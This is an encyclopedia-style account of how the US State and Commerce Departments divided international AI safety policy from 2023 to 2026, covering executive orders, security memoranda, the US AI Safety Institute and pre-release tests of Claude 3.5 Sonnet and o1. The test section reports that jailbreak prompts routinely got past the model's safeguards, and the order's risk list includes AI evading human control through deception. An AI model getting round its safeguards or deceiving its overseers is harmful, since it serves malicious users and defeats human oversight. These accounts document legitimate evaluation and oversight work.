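# The US Commerce and State Departments in AI safety policy, 2024

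## The two departments and AI safety at the start of 2024

In 2024 the State and Commerce Departments shared the international side of US AI safety policy. The State Department, which conducts American diplomacy, led general talks with other governments about AI. The Commerce Department, which looks after trade, industry and technical standards, led international work on AI standards. It also housed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new body that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and dealt directly with similar bodies abroad. President Joe Biden set out this division of work in an executive order on 30 October 2023 and added to it in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

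The two departments' responsibilities were never sharply divided. For example, an agreement between testing bodies in two countries is both technical work and diplomacy.

### The Commerce Department

On the day Biden signed the 2023 executive order on AI, the Department of Commerce named the agencies that would carry out its share of the work. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that also writes technical guidance. Companies follow this guidance because they find it useful or a customer asks for it; NIST does not regulate them. NIST had already published an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and Commerce placed the new US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had helped design the order.

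The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology with military uses, including advanced computer chips. It can refuse a licence or punish a company that sells without one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Foreign governments that dealt with Commerce on AI therefore met both agencies that could only persuade and one that could forbid a sale.

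### The State Department

State's main office for digital matters was the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (the Cyber bureau), which the department set up in April 2022. Nathaniel Fick, a former technology executive, led it as an ambassador-at-large, a rank that requires Senate confirmation. The bureau had three policy units, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The units for international cyberspace security and for communications policy had 37 staff each, and the unit for digital freedom had six. None focused mainly on AI.

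The Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology was more directly responsible for AI. State opened the envoy's office in January 2023 to cover AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and Seth Center was acting envoy in May 2024. Accounts differ on whom the envoy reported to. GAO wrote in January 2024 that the office reported through Fick. Fifteen months later, Love-Grayer, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that it reported directly to the Secretary of State (*Cyber Diplomacy*, 2025). The reporting line may have changed in between. Officials of the Cyber bureau told GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's where AI policy involved wider questions of internet governance.

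This overlap was partly by design. State officials told GAO that they kept roles on cyber issues "deliberately shared" across the department and decided case by case who would do what. GAO judged that the new bureau had strengthened American cyber diplomacy, though much of its evidence came from interviews with State officials. The officials also said that no single strategy directed their cyber diplomacy. In May 2024 the department published one, the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, which includes a section on AI governance.

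A separate office, the arms control bureau, was responsible for military uses of AI. It had its own under secretary and was outside Fick's chain of command.

State and Commerce were used to working together on technology abroad. GAO listed eleven agreements under which other agencies helped State's Cyber bureau with such work. Four of them, together worth an estimated $25 million, were with Commerce. Under the largest, Commerce staff advised foreign governments on adopting American cybersecurity frameworks. Under others, they supplied expertise for State's diplomatic campaign to keep untrusted suppliers out of 5G telephone networks. On AI, however, Commerce had a leading role of its own.

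### How the White House coordinated them

When a task needs several departments, or when departments disagree, the White House can bring them together through the National Security Council (NSC). Congress created the council in 1947 to advise the president and help departments cooperate (Congressional Research Service, *The National Security Council*, 2022). The NSC is formally a meeting of senior officials chaired by the president, but people also use the name for its staff and the committees beneath it.

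Day-to-day business goes to an interagency policy committee, where officials of about assistant secretary rank from each department concerned meet under a member of the NSC staff. Issues they cannot settle can go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries meet under the National Security Advisor. *US National Security Council (NSC)*, an explainer on the Trump-era system from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the Principals Committee's job as resolving major disagreements before the president has to step in.

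The Secretary of State is a member of the National Security Council by law and, under Biden's rules, also sat regularly on its Principals Committee. The Secretary of Commerce attended either body only when the subject called for it. This difference probably mattered less for AI than it would have for a war, since few discussions of AI standards or chip exports could go far without Commerce. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also created a White House AI Council, led by his deputy chief of staff for policy, and both secretaries were ordinary members of it.

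### AI safety, frontier models and safety institutes

Governments in 2024 mostly used "AI safety" in a narrow sense. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines it as a field of research that evaluates, prevents and mitigates risks from advanced AI systems. CSIS credits the definition to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a summit in November 2023. The definition does not appear in the declaration, but it is a fair summary of it. In the text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments worried about people deliberately misusing AI and about systems escaping control because they don't behave as humans intend. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought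 that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible.

Other people use "AI safety" to cover any harm from AI, including bias and unfair treatment. The US government was not consistent at first. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary of Commerce's announcement, includes algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content in the institute's planned work. A year later, CSIS cited the institute as its model for focusing exclusively on advanced systems. The term's working meaning seems to have narrowed in the institute's first year.

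"Advanced" here means at the frontier. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the best models of its time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The declaration also covered some specialised systems with comparably dangerous abilities. Biden's order used a different term, "dual-use foundation model", and a more fixed test. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), requires all of the following:

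- training on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw material that people have not labelled by hand;
- at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- usefulness across a wide range of contexts;
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

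The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards before release. The order's definition was based on a model's size and danger, while the Bletchley definition was based on how it ranked among current models. In 2024 the two largely covered the same few companies' products, but a model that better ones had overtaken could still meet the order's definition after it stopped meeting the Bletchley one.

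An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests models of this kind. CSIS described three functions for such institutes: research, testing, and guidance for companies and public agencies. The argument for combining them was that the science was young. Nobody had settled how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the people running the tests also had to invent them, and what they learned could go into the guidance.

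Most institutes cannot compel anyone. The European Union's AI Office, which joined the institutes' international network, is an exception because it also helps to enforce an AI law. A regulator can demand information, fine a company or keep a product off the market, whereas the US AISI saw models before release because their developers agreed to show them. CSIS likened the institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings. The comparison fits the ratings but not the agency's powers to set binding safety standards and order recalls, which the US AISI never had.

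An AI safety institute also does different work from a foreign ministry. Diplomats represent all of their government's interests and negotiate commitments on its behalf. Institute staff compare test methods and results with their counterparts elsewhere, much of which they can do without a treaty. The British government separated the two roles when it turned an existing taskforce into an institute. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reported that some of the taskforce's work stayed in its parent ministry as policy functions, while the institute was to give the ministry current information about AI risks. In Washington the separation was less clear, because the US AISI belonged to a cabinet department with foreign interests of its own.

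### The Bletchley Park summit

The British and American AI safety institutes both date from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined the summit's declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to support an international network of research on them.

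A smaller group met on the second day, made up of ten countries, the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not included. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records the participants' view that frontier models need testing both before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that external testing happens. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity and, where they could do so safely, to share results with countries where a model would be used. None of this was binding, but a government that wanted to examine an unreleased model could cite the statement when asking a company for access.

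Commerce announced the American institute on 1 November, while Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo was at the summit. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that it would lead the government's work on evaluating the safety of advanced AI. Britain launched its own institute the next day and called it the world's first. The British claim is the better one despite the later date, because Commerce had announced only that it would establish an institute. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as a permanent home for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had already spent four months building a team. The two governments meant their institutes to work together from the start. A year later, the UK AI Safety Institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be.

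### Orders, memoranda and statutes

Very little of this was based on laws Congress had passed for the purpose. A statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs, can create an agency, fund it and give it power over private companies. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can assign tasks and set deadlines, but only within powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already provide, and it cannot supply money. Under the closing provisions of Biden's 2023 order, agencies had to carry it out within existing law and with whatever funds Congress made available, and nobody could sue the government to enforce it.

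A presidential memorandum has much the same force inside the government as an executive order. Executive orders are numbered and published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, while a memorandum on national security goes to the departments concerned and can stay partly or wholly secret. Biden adopted the name National Security Memoranda for his directives in this field in February 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"* noted at the time.

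The NSC illustrates how a statute can outlast presidential memoranda. The 1947 statute, with amendments, is still in force. The rules on who attends and which committees meet come from a memorandum that each new president replaces. Trump did so in January 2025 with one that "prevails over any prior" presidential guidance on the subject, according to the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council* (2025).

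The US AISI's legal basis was weak because no statute established it and the 2023 order did not mention it by name. Commerce had set it up inside NIST to help with the department's tasks under the order. According to CSIS, leading AI companies wrote to Congress in July 2024 and again in October, asking it to authorise the institute in law. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the October letter. Congress did not act on the request that year. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the US Code with its notes, now lists it as revoked. The institute survived because it was part of NIST, and the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

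### Timeline, October 2023 to January 2025

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1 November 2023:** Commerce announces the US AISI as the Bletchley Park summit opens.
- **2 November 2023:** Britain launches its AI Safety Institute on the summit's last day.
- **April 2024:** The United States and Britain sign a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their institutes.
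- **6 May 2024:** State publishes its International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy.
- **May 2024:** Raimondo announces a plan for a global network of AI safety institutes at the AI Seoul Summit.
- **September 2024:** Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirm the network's first members.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25 on AI.
- **20–21 November 2024:** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
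- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.

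## How presidential orders divided the work

Biden divided AI work between the State and Commerce Departments in section 11 of his 2023 executive order and in parts of the 2024 security memorandum. Trump has since withdrawn both documents, and his own orders divide the work differently.

### Section 11 of the 2023 executive order

Section 11 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has four parts. In the first, Biden told the Secretary of State to lead two efforts. One was to expand talks with allies and partners, outside military and intelligence matters, so that they understood American AI policy and cooperated more closely. The other was to establish "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and using its benefits. As part of the second effort, State was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American AI companies had made, and to develop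 common principles for AI regulation and accountability in foreign countries. Biden set no deadline for either effort, so it was hard to judge at any point whether State had succeeded.

The second part gave Commerce more precise instructions. Commerce was to lead preparations for joint work with allies and with standards organisations, where experts from companies and governments agree on technical specifications. It had 270 days to write a plan, which could cover terminology, data handling, verifying that systems are trustworthy, and risk management. A report to the president was due 180 days after the plan. Commerce had to follow the principles in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and in a national standards strategy, which NIST says it also leads. Commerce therefore entered talks with allies with positions that NIST, its own agency, had largely shaped.

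In the third part, Biden gave State and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency, a year to publish both a playbook applying NIST's framework to conditions in other countries and an agenda for AI research abroad. In the fourth, he put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of working with allies to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from failures or attacks involving AI.

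The table counts the deadlines from 30 October 2023.

| Task (section) | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Deadline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand talks with allies and partners (11(a)(i)) | State | National security adviser, economic policy adviser, Office of Science and Technology Policy, others as appropriate | None | None specified |
| Establish an international framework for AI and coordinate the rest of section 11 (11(a)(ii)) | State | As above | None | Common regulatory and accountability principles |
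| Prepare joint work with allies and standards organisations (11(b)) | Commerce | State, others as appropriate | 26 July 2024 for the plan; 180 days later for the report | Plan for global engagement on AI standards; report to the president |
| Adapt NIST's framework to other countries (11(c)(i)) | State and USAID | Commerce, through NIST | 29 October 2024 | AI in Global Development Playbook |
| Set aims for AI research abroad (11(c)(ii)) | State and USAID | Energy, National Science Foundation | 29 October 2024 | Global AI Research Agenda |
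| Work with allies on AI risks to critical infrastructure (11(d)) | Homeland Security | State; others consulted | 26 July 2024 for the plan; 180 days later for the report | Plan for talks with other countries; report to the president |

If Commerce and Homeland Security each finished their plans on the last permitted day, their reports to the president were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office.

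### The 2024 security memorandum

The 2023 order called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed that memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but two passages deal directly with State and Commerce.

In section 3.3, Biden made Commerce, acting through the US AISI, the "primary" point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after release. The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a system's ability to act on its own. Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and holds the secret data needed to test for it. The National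 Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, was to develop classified tests of cyber abilities.

The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute was to tell the developer, so the company would hear from one part of the government rather than several. Agencies that tested AI systems had to send the institute their results within 30 days, subject to rules on secrecy. Agencies that wanted to use AI systems for national security decided which ones were fit for that use, and the institute had no say in the decision.

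The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute. An unnamed senior official used the same phrase to CSIS, according to its *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The description is reasonable because the memorandum, unlike the 2023 order, named the institute and listed its duties, though any later president could cancel the memorandum.

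Section 5 gave State 120 days to produce a strategy for advancing international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover allies and competitors, the United Nations, the Group of Seven large democracies and technical organisations. It also had to promote responsible use of AI in national security, a subject that Biden had excluded from State's general talks with allies a year earlier. State had to work with Commerce and four other bodies.

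The table lists the tasks most relevant to the two departments, with deadlines counted from 24 October 2024.

| Task (section) | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Deadline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as main contact for voluntary testing and lead unclassified tests before release (3.3(c)) | Commerce, through the US AISI | Others as appropriate | Continuing | A permanent testing capability |
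| Seek tests of at least two frontier models before release (3.3(e)(i)) | US AISI | None named; depends on companies | 22 April 2025 | Feedback to the national security adviser, other agencies and developers |
| Advise developers on testing and managing risks (3.3(e)(ii)) | US AISI | None named | 22 April 2025 | Guidance |
| Find ways to measure general abilities (3.3(e)(iii)) | US AISI | Others consulted as appropriate | 22 April 2025 | Benchmarks or other methods |
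| Report on safety tests (3.3(e)(v)) | US AISI | None named | 21 July 2025, then yearly | Report to the president |
| Develop classified cyber tests (3.3(f)(ii)) | NSA | US AISI | 21 February 2025 | Testing capability |
| Develop nuclear and radiological tests (3.3(f)(iii)) | Energy | US AISI, NSA | 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April 2025 | Testing capability; yearly assessment |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests (3.3(g)(i)) | Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI jointly | Defense and others consulted | 22 May 2025 | Roadmap |
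| Write a strategy on international AI norms (5(c)(i)) | State | Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, US Mission to the United Nations, USAID | 21 February 2025 | Strategy |
| Account for work under the memorandum (6(b)(i)) | State, Commerce and five others, separately | None named | 21 July 2025, then yearly for at least five years | Reports to the president |

### Where the tasks overlapped

In the 2023 order, State's and Commerce's tasks overlapped mainly in Commerce's work on standards, which also covered "cooperation and coordination, and information sharing" with allies. On a narrow reading, this means cooperation on standards only, because the clause opens by giving technical standards as its purpose. On a broad reading, Commerce could exchange almost any non-military information about AI with an ally. An agreement between the US AISI and a foreign institute to share test results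 fits the broad reading and State's task of expanding talks with allies equally well.

Biden also told State to coordinate the activities in subsections (b) to (e) of section 11, including the standards work. The reference to (e) was a minor drafting error, as the section has no such subsection. Commerce was to lead the standards work "in coordination with" State. Commerce could argue that it had the final word on standards because it was the lead, and State could argue the same because it coordinated all the activities.

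The memorandum added to the overlap. Commerce's standards plan could cover AI terminology, and State's new strategy had to promote shared international definitions and standards. The strategy also had to set out an approach to technical organisations, which Commerce was already dealing with. Commerce could sensibly have drafted the technical content while State won other governments' support for it, but neither document required this division.

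Section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum covers relations with companies, and section 5 covers relations with governments and international organisations. Neither mentions foreign AI safety institutes, which is surprising because Biden signed the memorandum less than four weeks before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met. The network's members were government bodies that did technical work, so it could have come under State's strategy, Commerce's testing role or the older standards mandate.

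### What "lead" and "in coordination with" required

Both documents define many terms, but not "lead" or "in coordination with", though their practical meaning is fairly clear. The lead department has to produce the output by the deadline, and its secretary answers to the president if it doesn't. A department that must act "in coordination with" another has to involve it during the work. "In consultation with" is weaker and means asking for the other department's views. The drafters seem to have meant the two phrases to differ, because they told Homeland Security to coordinate with State on infrastructure but only to consult other agencies.

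Neither phrase gives the supporting department a veto, so Commerce had to involve State in its standards work but did not need State's approval for the plan. Both documents also use the words "as appropriate" throughout, which leaves the lead department some freedom to choose which other agencies to involve.

Another part of the memorandum, on building power supplies and data centres, used the word "coordinate". CSIS read this as a tacit admission that the White House could only persuade, since Congress and state governments held much of the authority. State and Commerce, by contrast, both answer to the president, who could order either to give way. But that would take up the president's time, and few disagreements about AI standards seem important enough to justify it.

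The closing provisions of both White House documents also preserved the authority that the law gives each department. For example, leading on diplomacy did not let State take over export licences from BIS, and Commerce's lead on standards left State's legal powers over foreign relations intact.

The 2023 order and the memorandum pointed to different bodies for settling disputes. The order assigned the White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work. The council's chair could set up smaller groups of members, but the order gave the council no voting rule and no express power to overrule a secretary. The memorandum relied on the NSC system. Departments reported to the president through the national security adviser, and the NSC's Deputies Committee had to approve a companion framework on the government's own use of AI. A dispute over talks with a foreign institute could have gone to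 either body, but the NSC was more likely because its committees already handled such disputes.

The memorandum also set up a group of departments' chief AI officers to coordinate work on AI in national security systems. The founding members included State's officer but not Commerce's, although members of an existing committee on national security systems could also join.

### Deadlines after the change of administration

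Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, and every dated task in the table above fell due after his departure. State's strategy was due on 21 February 2025, a date also given in *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The institute's first tests and guidance were due on 22 April. Trump won the presidential election twelve days after the signing, so from then on the officials responsible knew a new administration would receive the results.

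State does not appear to have published its strategy. It may have delivered one privately, because Biden asked State only to "produce" a strategy, whereas he had told State and USAID to "publish" their playbook. A strategy that followed Biden's instructions would have been hard to deliver after 20 January, when Trump revoked the 2023 order, 32 days before the strategy was due. The norms in the strategy had to be as consistent as possible with American domestic policy, including that order.

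Two other State Department documents are easily mistaken for the missing strategy. The cyberspace and digital policy strategy came out in May 2024, five months before Biden asked for the missing one. The other, a data and AI strategy from September 2025, covers the department's own use of AI, including training for diplomats, according to a later update to Werner (2023), in *U.S. Department of State Unveils Groundbreaking AI Strategy*.

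### How Trump withdrew both documents

The 2023 order ended first, when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. This ended the departments' duties under section 11 but did not automatically cancel what they had already produced. Three days later, in an order reproduced by the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of American "dominance" in AI, or propose doing so.

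The security memorandum lasted much longer. On his first day Trump also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. The White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), signed on 14 March, withdrew one on the national security workforce and one on arms sales, but left the AI memorandum in place. The institute's charter therefore remained formally in force when the institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and for another year after that. It is unclear how far the departments still followed the memorandum in that period.

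Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

### The July 2025 exports order and AI Action Plan

Trump's first major order dividing foreign AI work between the two departments was *Executive Order 14320*, signed on 23 July 2025. It created a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data centre equipment, models and applications. Commerce had 90 days to set it up in consultation with State and the White House science office. Groups of companies propose packages, and Commerce chooses among them after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the science office.

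Most of State's work begins after Commerce has chosen the packages. The Secretary of State chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which brings together government loans, guarantees, investment and insurance for them. State is also responsible for a single government strategy to promote exports of American AI "technologies and standards", and for coordinating American participation in international initiatives on deploying AI.

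Under Biden, Commerce led the international work on AI standards and State supported it. The exports order put State in charge of promoting American standards abroad, at least where they help to sell American products. The order does not mention the standards organisations in which Commerce's experts work, so it probably did not change that part of Commerce's role.

*America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies that the White House published on the same day, covers similar topics. Under its passage on exports, quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Commerce is to gather and select the proposals. State and the government's finance agencies are then to "coordinate with" Commerce to arrange deals that meet American security requirements. The plan also puts State and Commerce jointly in charge of arguing for American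 positions in diplomatic and standards bodies, partly to counter Chinese influence there. This shared lead replaced separate leads for diplomacy and standards. The plan kept much of what Biden had decided on testing in 2024, giving CAISI, within Commerce, the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

### The 2026 orders

Changes in June 2026 affected Commerce more. On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which covers the cyber abilities of frontier models. It gives the lead to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. They were to design a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to agree with developers on a voluntary system that would let the government examine the most capable models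 for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to qualify.

Commerce appears in this section of the order only as one of the bodies to consult, through NIST, and State does not appear anywhere in the order. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA had developed classified cyber tests in coordination with the US AISI, which was the developers' main contact. Now the NSA and its partners deal with developers directly.

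The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. The Research Service also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from attack. That shift would help explain the choice of agencies, since the NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks than NIST. The report adds that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests.

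Three days later, Trump's new security memorandum ended Commerce's remaining formal role from the 2024 arrangement. Biden had addressed his memorandum to both secretaries, but Trump addressed his to the Secretary of State and not the Secretary of Commerce. The new memorandum doesn't mention CAISI or give another body the institute's job as main contact for voluntary testing. CAISI can still test models for companies that agree to it, and the Action Plan still recommends this testing, but a presidential memorandum no longer supports CAISI's requests to other agencies for test results.

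State is to write a new strategy with a narrower purpose than the one Biden had requested. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, is to analyse foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. State is to consult the director and plan how to work with allies against those threats and share the findings with them. The White House text sets no deadline and does not name Commerce as a partner.

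The arrangement may soon change again. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, five days after telling agencies to call the technology "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders listed in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, with none from State or Commerce. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play.

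## Commerce's part: testing, guidance, standards and reporting rules

In 2024 the Commerce Department relied mostly on voluntary measures for AI safety. The US AISI tested models that companies chose to share and wrote nonbinding guidance. Its parent agency, NIST, planned how to promote common AI standards abroad. BIS, the export control agency, proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but the rule never took effect.

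### How the institute worked

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told Gregory Allen of CSIS in a July 2024 interview that she was trying to build a "nimble startup" inside the government (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She thought NIST was a good home for the institute because it had done basic research for more than a century and had written its AI Risk Management Framework with outside experts. She expected to revise the institute's guidance often, since advice that was right in July might be wrong six months later.

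The institute was able to hire people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

Kelly thought the institute could respond faster to new models because it was not a regulator. She also thought companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since a serious accident would put off customers. But customers may not be put off by every kind of harm. A bank will avoid a model that gives its own customers bad advice, but it may not care whether a stranger can use the same model to plan a cyberattack on somebody else. Allen asked why the government was needed at all if companies already wanted to be safe. Kelly answered that the stakes were high and that the government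 knew things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies did not.

Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened. It starts from the principles that the benefits of AI depend on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's three goals were to advance that science, to spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations working on them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the obstacles included a lack of standard measurements for frontier models and poorly developed test methods. The institute had just opened an office in the San Francisco area, where most of the AI companies and many potential recruits were.

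NIST had help from a consortium of about 280 outside organisations, which it announced in February 2024. Members included AI developers, universities, campaign groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. A presentation by NIST's chief AI adviser, Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, lists five working groups, on generative AI risks, AI-generated content, measuring models' abilities, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and safety and security. Members commented on drafts and could then adopt the results.

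### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

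Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Either company could have withheld a model without legal penalty. But Kelly told CSIS that the leading developers had already promised such testing in commitments to the White House and the Group of Seven, so a refusal would have been embarrassing. Eight weeks after the announcement, Biden's security memorandum made the institute the companies' main government contact for these tests.

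### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave the American and British institutes early access to its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, which it released on 22 October 2024. The institutes ran separate tests but helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results.

Staff began with trial runs on practice tasks, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). They looked for faults in the set-up that made the model seem less capable than it was, and fixed them before the full tests. The institutes had only a limited period to test the model, while users would have months to learn how to get the most out of it, so a careless set-up could have made it look safer than it was.

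In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, taking a series of steps with software tools. The testers' program sent it a task, and the model replied with its reasoning and a command. The program ran the command on an isolated computer system and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

The US AISI tested Claude on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory skills that human experts had also taken. Claude did much worse than the experts on DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, where it could write and run its own programs. Because the questions covered ordinary research rather than weapons, the results measured only general skills that a weapon-maker might also need. The UK AISI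 did not publish its biology results.

The US AISI tested Claude's cyberattack skills on 40 public challenges, each of which required finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Claude had ten attempts at each challenge and solved 13 of them at least once, while the best comparison model solved 14. The UK AISI used 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private, so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Claude solved 90% of the challenges suited to a technical person with little knowledge of security and 36% of those suited to someone with one to three years' experience in it, compared with 82% and 29% for the best comparison model. The gap at the harder level is one task out of 14.

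**Software and AI development.** The US AISI asked Claude to improve other machine-learning models and scored the results on a scale from 0%, meaning no improvement, to 100%, meaning the most that humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. This matters for safety because a model that is good at AI research could be used to make other systems more dangerous.

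The US and UK AISIs both tested the model's safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK AISI also used private ones and could routinely get past them. The institutes noted in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that developers may have further protections outside the model. Even so, this was the most worrying result, because it meant a malicious user could probably use any dangerous abilities the model had.

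The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) described the testing as a way to ensure that the model met ASL-2, a level of precautions in Anthropic's safety policy. But the institutes warned in their report that the results should not be taken as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release, a decision that belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, an independent testing group.

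The institutes published their scores and methods on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. They did not publish their advice to Anthropic, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the tests changed the model.

### The test of o1

In their second joint report, the institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December 2024. They followed much the same procedure but did not test safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, and it often made mistakes when using tools or formatting answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adjusted their software to help the model recover from such errors, and warned that a better-prepared version might score higher.

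The table gives each model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks for a security apprentice | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
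| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

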